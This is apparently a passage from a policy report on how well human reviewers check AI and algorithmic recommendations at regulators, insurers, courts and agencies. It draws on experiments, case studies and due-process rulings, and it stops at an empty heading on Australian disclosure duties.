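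Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive number means the combination of human and AI did better.

| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| The better of the human and the AI, each working alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

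If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that a randomly chosen person with AI beats a randomly chosen person without it about 65% of the time. A *g* of −0.35 means that a person and an AI together beat whichever of them is better alone only about 40% of the time. So people usually do better with AI than without it, but the pair tends to do worse than its stronger member would alone.

The results depend heavily on whether the human or the AI performs better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone when the human was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained most from AI when it was better than they were. These findings are compatible. For example, a case manager who is right 70% of the time might reach 82% with a tool that is right 90% of the time. She would be 12 percentage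 points more accurate than she is alone, but eight points less accurate than the tool is alone.

To see why this happens, suppose that an official reviews a tool's yes-or-no recommendations. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the official corrects, and *f* the share of right ones that the official mistakenly overturns. The accuracy of the final decisions is:

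*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *fa*

The review improves accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The table shows 1,000 decisions by an official who corrects 40% of the tool's mistakes and overturns 5% of its correct recommendations.

| Tool's accuracy | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |

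The official is equally skilled in every row, but their review reduces errors with the weakest tool and adds errors with the strongest. To improve on a tool that is right 98% of the time, the official would have to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. As models improve, fewer reviewers will meet that threshold.

The regulator may still have reasons to keep the official, since the law may require a person to decide for the sake of something other than accuracy, such as accountability. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the eight corrected mistakes in the last row would have closed cases against dangerous doctors, and the 49 new ones led the regulator to investigate harmless complaints for a few weeks, many regulators would accept the exchange. It would be indefensible if the official had prevented eight needless investigations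 but closed 49 cases against dangerous doctors.

A regulator also cannot easily establish that its tool makes better decisions than the person using it, because the usual accuracy figure only measures how often the tool agrees with the regulator's past rulings.

The averages have limits. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The studies varied enormously, so an average is a poor guide to any particular regulator. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage.

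In the 2026 analysis, combinations of humans and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. At a regulator, software might search for earlier complaints while an official interviews the complainant, so that each contributes something the other lacks. This finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### First judgments, explanations and effort

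Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to improve the review by changing how people receive the advice. They tested cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. These features reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with explanations alone. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a regulator that chose software by staff preference could easily pick a design that does less to prevent over-reliance.

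A first judgment probably helps because it gives the official something to compare with the advice. If an Assistant Registrar has already noted "possible pattern of surgical errors, investigate" and the AI recommends closing the case, she will have to explain to herself why closing it is better. Without that note, she may read the file looking for reasons to agree with the AI.

People can rely less on an AI without getting better at detecting its errors. Someone who stubbornly keeps to a first answer, for example, will reject good advice along with bad. In the terms used above, a forcing function is worth having if it raises *c* by more than enough to make up for any rise in *f*. An experiment that reports only how often people accepted wrong advice can't show whether this condition is met, because it leaves out how often they rejected good advice.

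Findings on the effects of AI explanations appear to conflict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises research on people showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI that explained itself was associated with larger improvements in human performance.

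If a tool is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their average score, even if they become worse at noticing its mistakes. The average improvement is therefore the wrong measure for a regulator that employs a reviewer to catch those mistakes.

How easy an explanation is to check depends on what it refers to. If a tool recommends an investigation because the surgeon has had two earlier complaints about the same operation, and links to both, an official can confirm that in minutes. A list of words that raised a risk score is much harder to check, because the official can see that the words appear in the complaint but not whether they justify the score. Even a clear explanation may not stop people from following a biased tool. The hiring and banking professionals could see exactly how many marks the tool gave for being male, and still followed it as readily as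 the fair one.

It also has to be easy for people to correct the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. This risk applies directly to software that drafts reasons for closing a complaint, because disagreeing with the draft takes more work than agreeing with it.

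More general efforts to help reviewers have had mixed success. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people who made judgments with help from an AI that was usually but not always right, and concludes that meaningfully helping such people is difficult.

A human reviewer can also make a procedure seem fairer without making it more accurate. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions. People generally regard decisions by a machine as less fair than decisions by a human judge. Having a human consider an algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision removed at least some of that gap. Participants rated the procedure and could not know whether the human would have caught a bad recommendation. Public confidence is valuable to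 a regulator, but it would be just as high if the reviewer approved every recommendation.

### How far the findings apply to a disciplinary panel

Many of these experiments put participants in much the same position as a triage official who works alone through a queue of short files. Those experiments are less like the work of a disciplinary panel, which spends days on one case, hears witnesses, discusses the evidence and writes reasons. The panel's members are also specialists or trained lay people doing a task they know.

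Expertise seems to reduce automation bias when it matches the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. In the few studies that found automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks, the signs were much weaker. The caseworkers are an exception, because they too were answering questions from their own field.

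Evidence about judges is also fairly reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, found little sign that judges rely on them too much. The first field trial, of 1,891 cases, found no effect on the judges' decisions. A panel might therefore be more likely to ignore a risk score than to follow it. But these scores are brief and separate from the evidence. An AI summary of a 600-page record may be the first account of the case that a panel member reads, so she could hardly ignore it.

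A hearing offers some protection against a bad summary. The professional's lawyer can point out what it omits, and a witness may contradict it, whereas nobody in the hiring experiment argued the rejected applicant's side. The protection is much weaker when a panel decides from documents alone, or when the professional has no lawyer and does not attend.

The effect of deliberation is harder to predict, because the participants in these experiments decided alone. One member who has read the transcript could correct two who have read only the summary. But if all three have read the same summary, they may share the same mistake, and their agreement would make them more confident in it. The order in which they speak could also matter, just as it matters whether one person sees the advice before or after forming a view.

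Having to give reasons should make a panel more careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias, whereas complex tasks and time pressure may increase it. A panel is publicly accountable, but its cases are complex and it may be short of time. The benefit also depends on who writes the reasons. A member who has to explain why she believed one nurse and not another must go back to what each of them said. If she receives a draft that already explains this, she can be accountable for reasons she never worked out.

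## Why does human review fail in working agencies?

In a working agency, human review also depends on how many cases the software sends to staff, how long they have for each one and how much extra work it takes to disagree with the software. Only one of the examples below comes from a professional regulator, the State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers. The others come from an insurer, an immigration department, a child-welfare hotline and the criminal courts.

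### Too many flags

In October 2020, California held its bar exam online for the first time. According to the State Bar of California, 8,920 of the 9,301 examinees took it online. ExamSoft, which supplied the software, recorded video and sound of them, and an AI tool then searched the recordings for anomalies, such as an examinee leaving the desk or having a drink in view.

Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021) describes several layers of human review. A proctor checked each recording. State Bar staff reviewed the flagged ones and sent a notice to anyone they still suspected. Managers then studied the video more closely and upheld a notice only if they found "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020).

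The table gives figures as of 8 January 2021 from ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

| Stage | Examinees | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 3,190 | 100% |
| Sent a notice | 432 | 13.5% |
| Found in breach | 47 | 1.5% |
| Still undecided | 6 | 0.2% |

The software had flagged 36% of the people who took the exam online, and the State Bar cleared about 98% of those flagged. Without human review, more than 3,000 people might have faced sanctions on evidence that the State Bar found too weak. But the first staff review kept 432 cases open, and managers dropped almost nine in ten of those after a second review.

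Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of the examinees, told the ABA Journal that the State Bar had sent the notices without any human review. The State Bar said staff had reviewed the flagged videos first. The fall from 3,190 flags to 432 notices supports the State Bar's account, but a reviewer working quickly can confirm a flag without finding out why the flagged behavior occurred. Reginald Dulaney's laptop crashed during the first essay question, and he spent almost three hours on the phone to technical support. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that he then received a notice for using an electronic device. He had used a phone, so a reviewer who checked only that would have agreed with the allegation.

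The number of flags made careful review difficult. The exam lasted 9.5 hours, so watching all the footage of the flagged examinees would have taken about 30,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of full-time work for one person. The State Bar had about three months before it announced the results. Staff presumably had to concentrate on the moments the software had picked out, which could easily show an examinee looking away from the camera but might not show an innocent reason for it.

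Examinees who were later cleared had ten days to answer a notice that could lead to a score of zero or a negative mark on their character evaluation. According to the EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes such software), the notices contained only a short summary, such as "No audible sound was detected", and examinees could not watch the video before replying. Some hired lawyers. The State Bar first said that examinees contesting a finding could not take the next exam, in February, while their case was pending, but later let them register.

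New York also used ExamSoft, yet it investigated only 13 of its 5,150 remote examinees. California sent notices to 4.8% of its online examinees, about 19 times New York's rate of investigation. Californians are unlikely to have cheated 19 times as often. The states set their own rules, and they probably also differed in what they thought a flag proved. Florida's staff reviewed every flagged video and pursued what its bar examiners called a "relatively small number" of cases.

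California's admissions director said that 3,000 flags were "not alarming" for an exam of that size, and that the alternative to online testing was to halt the exam. Not all of the 47 breaches were cheating, since they included having food or drink in the room, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). The figures also do not measure how many of the 5,730 unflagged examinees cheated.

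### Too little time

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, did little more than sign the refusals. Cigna's software, PxDx, checked whether the company accepted the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, the claim went to a Cigna doctor to refuse. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

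Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. In 100 hours, an Assistant Registrar at the GMC could spend 15 minutes on each of 400 complaints. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared their cases.

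A slower review can also fail if the reviewer applies the same rule as the software. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test.

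Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It said that PxDx applied to only about 50 low-cost procedures, paid 94% of claims automatically and matched codes without algorithms or AI. It also said that the process denied nobody care because it took place after treatment, and that most patients paid nothing extra. Cigna said its doctors reviewed the claims that did not match. It later said they reviewed these claims individually, in batches of up to 50, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

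These points suggest that patients were probably harmed less, but they do not address the criticism of the doctors' review. The 94% of claims that Cigna paid automatically never needed a doctor's signature, and Cigna gave no alternative to the 1.2-second figure in its reply. It also matters little whether the software counts as AI, because a doctor who signs a refusal without opening the file has not reviewed the claim.

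Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the software. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling established only that the patients had a plausible claim. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that August, the two sides proposed to continue written arguments until March 2027 on whether the case can be a class action.

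Regulators have backlogs, and managers who count closed complaints can create pressure similar to Cigna's, even though a regulator does not save the cost of a medical bill by closing a complaint. This can happen even when reviewers are supposed to read the file. Cigna's internal dashboards allotted four minutes for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance, and doctors complained that this was too little time to do the job well, according to a later ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, an organisation of American doctors that campaigns for public health insurance.

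AI summaries can leave reviewers short of time in a less obvious way. The UK Home Office, which handles immigration, uses generative AI to summarise asylum interviews. In an evaluation cited by the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the output of the department's asylum tools. Caseworkers who doubt a summary can go back to the interview, but doing so for every case would use up much of the time the summaries were meant to save. If a regulator has already raised caseloads to reflect the expected savings, staff may have no time to check.

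### Unequal effort

The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to people's records and recommends next steps for immigration staff to consider. These cover matters such as removal from the UK and how people on immigration bail must report to officials. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

In August 2025, Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, complained about the tool to the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator. Its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) draws on training manuals that the Home Office released in redacted form. Caseworkers have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. For several kinds of recommendation, including removals, they also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues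 that these features encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations without much thought, especially when the department wants to clear a backlog.

The group's complaint also covers a tool that recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker. It could not recommend ending the tracking. The training materials suggest that quality checkers could send back a caseworker's decision to switch someone to a handheld tracker, but could only give feedback on a decision to keep the tag. The Home Office said it stopped using this tool in August 2023, but Privacy International cites a letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation.

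The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which concerned an earlier freedom-of-information dispute. It said that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in the main casework system for it to take effect. The department also checks a random sample from its data and rules each year. The Commissioner accepted this description, but was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the manuals, and did not test how carefully caseworkers reviewed the recommendations.

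Having no targets removes one source of pressure, but caseworkers still have to do the extra typing. The extra step for accepted recommendations is a better answer because it gives the caseworker a second chance to stop. However, it comes after the caseworker has agreed, when there may seem little reason to reconsider.

A Home Office evaluation recorded an "increased accepted rate" for recommendations compared with the previous way of working. Privacy International treats this as a sign that human review may be failing, but staff could also have accepted more recommendations because they had improved. The evaluation also found that staff who rejected a recommendation chose the reason "not listed" disproportionately often, so the requirement to explain rejections added work without always producing a useful explanation.

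American bail courts offer better evidence that decision-makers respond to the consequences they expect for themselves. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects. For example, a judge may expect more blame when a released person reoffends if the release went against the recommendation.

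The same thing could happen at a professional regulator. If a tool recommends closing a complaint, an official who closes it can point to the tool, while one who investigates must explain the extra work and may look foolish if nothing comes of it. Asking staff to explain only their disagreements with the tool gives them another reason to agree. Those explanations may be useful, but the regulator gets none for the decisions that the tool influenced most.

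### Cases nobody sees

An investigation usually reveals the mistake when a tool wrongly marks a harmless complaint as serious. But if the tool marks a serious complaint as harmless and an official closes the case, the doctor has no reason to appeal, and the patient may not be able to tell whether poor surgery or bad luck caused the bad result. The regulator may learn of its mistake only if somebody else complains.

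The hypothetical triage tool described earlier flagged 1,800 harmless complaints and missed 200 serious ones. Suppose the regulator investigates every flagged complaint and closes the rest, and one in ten of the professionals in the missed cases receives a new complaint within a year. The regulator would see 1,800 unnecessary investigations but only 20 signs of missed danger. A manager who judged the tool by its known mistakes would conclude that it was far too cautious and might raise the threshold for a flag. The regulator would then open fewer unnecessary investigations but miss more serious complaints, mostly without knowing it.

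The problem gets worse if the regulator uses its own decisions to train the next version of the tool, because a serious complaint that staff closed on the tool's advice is labeled harmless in the training data.

Most of a professional regulator's information is about the people it investigates, so it learns much more about excessive caution than about excessive leniency. Bail courts have the reverse problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) points out that courts can observe misconduct only among defendants whom judges release. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see how a detained defendant would have behaved.

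Appeals are a poor measure of error even when people know they have lost something. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, according to a company document, so it could have learned little from a low appeal rate about how many of its refusals were wrong.

Staff may also notice errors but be unable to report them to anyone who can correct them. The ICO has reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a border watch-list system introduced in October 2024. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, staff had no dedicated way to report wrong records, so officers wrongly stopped people for extra checks. In the system's first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. After the department introduced a temporary reporting system, staff reported more than 6,500 incidents by March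 2026, and the department removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

Helios was a database problem, not a failure of AI. But before the reporting system existed, a manager could have mistaken a small number of reports for a small number of errors. Border officers had a traveller in front of them who could object, whereas triage staff may close a low-scoring complaint without ever speaking to the patient or the doctor. A reporting channel alone would therefore reveal little, and the regulator would also have to reread a sample of closed complaints.

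### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

Human review can catch a tool's mistakes, as it did at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, a task much like complaint triage. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be taken into care or become the subject of another report. If the predicted chance of being taken into care was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

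The county later discovered that a technical fault had sometimes made the software record zeros for information that was in the county's files, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

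The workers did not ignore the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that it would correctly have labelled mandatory; afterwards they investigated 71%. But they did not follow it blindly either:

- Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others.
- They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that it had labelled mandatory by mistake.
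- They investigated about 30% of reports with the lowest displayed scores.

The investigation results suggest that the workers were right to ignore the low scores. When they investigated a report whose displayed score of 11 to 15 should have been higher, the county opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for other reports in that range.

Workers were less successful when the score was too high, except at the very top of the scale. This is the less worrying weakness for a regulator.

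De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success mainly to access to the original information. The workers had heard or read the allegation, could open the county's records and had time to do so. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The county did not show them an explanation of the score. An explanation might have helped them find the fault, but it might also have discouraged them from looking at the records.

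The county had not planned the fault as an experiment, so the researchers could not test which of these conditions mattered, and most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones. But the study examined real decisions about children, made by people who did this work for a living. Needing a supervisor's approval made disagreement harder than agreement, yet workers still disagreed with about a third of the mandatory labels. Unequal effort discourages overrides but does not necessarily prevent them.

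### Judges whose overrides lowered accuracy

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release defendants before trial. They examined whether these overrides reduced misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

Releasing more people usually leads to more misconduct, so a simple comparison would be unfair to lenient judges. The researchers instead compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 out of 100 defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 70 with the lowest risk scores. Because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, they could use more lenient judges' decisions to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have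 behaved.

When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' decisions increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The successful judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm as often as the others did, and for similar-looking defendants. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

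Triage staff could react the same way after a scandal about a dangerous surgeon, investigating every surgeon for a month without getting better at recognising the dangerous ones. Public scrutiny may not help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

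### Why the call workers did better

The two studies can be reconciled because they measured different skills. The child-welfare study tested whether call workers noticed when a fault had changed the score, while the bail study tested whether judges could improve on an algorithm that was working as intended. The call workers might have done no better than the judges at improving on a working algorithm, since the child-welfare study did not compare their overrides with what would have happened if they had followed correct scores.

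Whether human review works also depends on the kind of mistake. In Allegheny County, the software might count no earlier child-welfare contacts when the file showed several, and a call worker who opened the file could see them. Bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, but they had to use it to make a better prediction, because no document could show them whether a defendant would return to court.

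A professional regulator needs both skills. If a triage tool misses two earlier complaints about the same surgeon, a case manager with access to the files can correct it, much as the call workers did. If a tool such as PRONE-HP estimates that a pharmacist has a high risk of another complaint, the case manager is more like the judge. She may think the pharmacist seems trustworthy, but adjusting the estimate to fit that impression could easily make it less accurate.

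But many disciplinary decisions are not predictions. American bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so the bail study could measure their accuracy. A panel that decides whether a nurse was dishonest is judging a past event, and one that chooses between a warning and a suspension must also weigh fairness and public confidence. Later events may not show whether either panel was right. The bail study is therefore a strong reason to doubt instinctive overrides of a risk score, but it gives little support for letting software decide whether someone committed misconduct or what the penalty should be.

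The call workers had learned to read the files before they had a score to rely on, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether workers who joined later would do as well. A regulator that introduces a triage tool now will also start with experienced staff who know how to assess a complaint without it. Its early results may look reassuring for that reason, but become a less reliable guide as those people leave.

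## What can the professional or the complainant find out and challenge?

When staff overlook a tool's mistake, the people involved in the case may still catch it. A surgeon knows which operation a summary has left out, and a patient knows when a closure letter misdescribes his complaint. But they can't correct a score or summary they don't know exists.

### Fair procedure, stage by stage

A professional facing discipline generally has a right to notice of the allegation, access to the evidence, a hearing, reasons for the decision and some form of appeal. In the US, these rights rest largely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which stops public bodies from taking a person's property without a fair procedure. Courts there usually treat a professional licence as property for this purpose.

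The table applies these general principles to AI. The principles were developed for human evidence, so the last column is an inference and not settled law.

| Stage | What the professional should get | Should the regulator disclose an AI score or summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The allegation, in enough detail to answer it | Yes, if the score is one of the grounds for acting |
| Access to evidence | The material the decision-maker will rely on | Yes, if it is in the decision-maker's papers, along with the documents behind any summary |
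| Hearing | A chance to answer before an impartial decision-maker | Yes, if the panel will consider it, and early enough for the professional's own expert to test it |
| Reasons | The findings and the basis for them | Yes, if it influenced the findings or the penalty |
| Appeal | Review by another panel or a court | Yes, if the first decision-maker relied on it |

Disclosure matters most when nobody holds a hearing. Under the draft General Medical Council Order, as the Department of Health and Social Care explains it, the GMC would have to send a doctor its reasons before referring her to a case examiner, and consider any written reply. The case examiner would then decide on written evidence alone. If he found her fitness to practise impaired and proposed a sanction, she would have at least 28 days to respond. If she did not, he could impose the sanction, up to removal from the register.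 If software had summarised the file, a doctor too ill to open her post could therefore lose her registration without anyone pointing out what the summary omitted.

### Evidence or only a lead?

Suppose a triage tool gives a complaint about a pharmacist a high score. Investigators obtain her dispensing records, which show that she repeatedly supplied the wrong dose, and the regulator relies on those records at the hearing. The score only prompted the investigation, much as an anonymous phone call might have. She can defend herself without seeing the score, so a fair hearing probably does not require the regulator to disclose it.

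If the regulator instead tells the panel that the pharmacist should be suspended because the tool predicts another complaint, the tool's score is evidence. She needs to know what went into it, because it may include a complaint about another pharmacist with the same name.

A panel can also treat a lead as evidence without realising it. An investigator might describe the pharmacist as "high risk" in a covering note, and the panel might read this as the investigator's own judgement. Interim suspensions are especially difficult because the panel assesses risk before anyone has established the facts. Under the draft Order, a panel could act in urgent cases without waiting for the doctor's response, and the measure could last up to 18 months. The panel would have to give her its reasons, but if they left out a score that had influenced the panel, she would not know to challenge it.

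Even a fair hearing can't reveal whether a tool selects people for investigation unfairly. If the tool adds points for foreign training, the regulator may investigate careless pharmacists who trained abroad and miss equally careless ones who trained at home. Every pharmacist the regulator disciplines may be guilty, and none could detect the pattern from her own file. To detect it, professionals would need figures for the whole caseload.

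### Loomis: a secret score with warnings

Two American cases about secret scores, neither involving a licence, reached different results. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a police officer. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and cited a report from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, that rated him a high risk to the community, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it calculated the score. Loomis argued that this secrecy denied him due process because he could not challenge the tool's scientific validity.

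In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The trial judge had explained that other factors supported the risk score, so the score had not determined the outcome, a point the tool's vendor emphasises (Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*). The court allowed judges to consider such scores only with warnings, including that the method was secret and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population (Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*). It was also concerned about how the tool's risk factors correlated with race (Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*). Justice Abrahamson's concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* added that a judge who considers a score must set out meaningful reasoning on the record.

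Warnings about a tool are a weak substitute for access to its method. A judge who knows that the method is secret still can't tell whether a particular score is too high. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, a warning did not stop professionals from following a biased tool.

### Houston: scores that nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. EVAAS, a software product from SAS, compared that progress with the state average. For part of that period, the result made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective based on their EVAAS scores. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014, according to Education Week (2017).

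SAS kept its code secret from the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them. Recalculating one teacher's score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would have had.

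In its 2017 *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court had overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director. The Houston court agreed that the teachers also needed a chance to test the evidence against them.

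The district argued that due process did not entitle teachers to SAS's trade secrets. The court accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but held that the proper remedy in that case was to overturn the district's policy. The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The court said it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score, given the district's targets.

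The teachers lost their other claims. The court held that a crude measure could still be rational, and that the teachers had received enough notice of how the district would judge them. It allowed the due-process claim to go to trial but did not finally decide it. The district later settled, agreeing to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT.

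### Which case is closer to professional discipline?

For most purposes, licensing discipline is closer to Houston than to Loomis. A board that revokes a licence takes away a person's livelihood, as a school district does when it dismisses a teacher, and it has to justify doing so. Loomis had already pleaded guilty, and the judge was choosing a sentence using many kinds of information. A board that has not yet established misconduct can't use a prediction about the future in place of that finding.

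Loomis is more relevant once a panel has found misconduct and is choosing a penalty. Suppose a nurse has admitted stealing drugs, and the panel considers her treatment records, her employer's evidence and a score for her risk of stealing again. If the panel would have chosen the same penalty without the score, a court following Loomis might accept the score's use with warnings. If a policy requires suspension above a certain score, the case is much more like Houston, even if the board calls the score "one factor".

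Neither ruling binds licensing boards across the US. *Loomis* is a state court's decision about criminal sentencing, and the Houston opinion comes from a trial-level court. But the Houston opinion gives boards a practical reason to insist on access when they buy a tool, because they could lose the right to rely on the tool's scores if the vendor keeps its method secret.

Summaries are easier to challenge than scores. A doctor who has both the summary and the original file can show that the summary leaves out a consent form, without knowing how the language model works. Disclosing the summary takes the regulator little effort and lets someone with a strong reason to find mistakes check it.

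### An explanation without the source code

EU law offers a middle way between a secret score and full disclosure. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. Its statement that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" did not explain the refusal.

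The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the claimant had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. The person has to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

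A regulator could tell a nurse that she scored 83, that two earlier complaints raised her score by 40 points, and that staff investigate anyone above 70. If one of those complaints was about somebody else, she could then point that out. This explanation would be more useful to her than the source code, although an expert looking for a calculation error might still need the code.

If an organisation thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice ruled out a general exemption for trade secrets, such as Austria's. A vendor's confidentiality clause therefore doesn't determine what the professional may see, and a judge can examine the method even if the professional can't.

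This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. A score that staff nearly always follow may qualify under the SCHUFA ruling, but one that a panel weighs with other evidence may not. Professionals can still use their general right of access to ask for the personal data a regulator holds about them, which can include a score. UK courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, and the UK's separate safeguards depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved.

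### Australia's new disclosure duty

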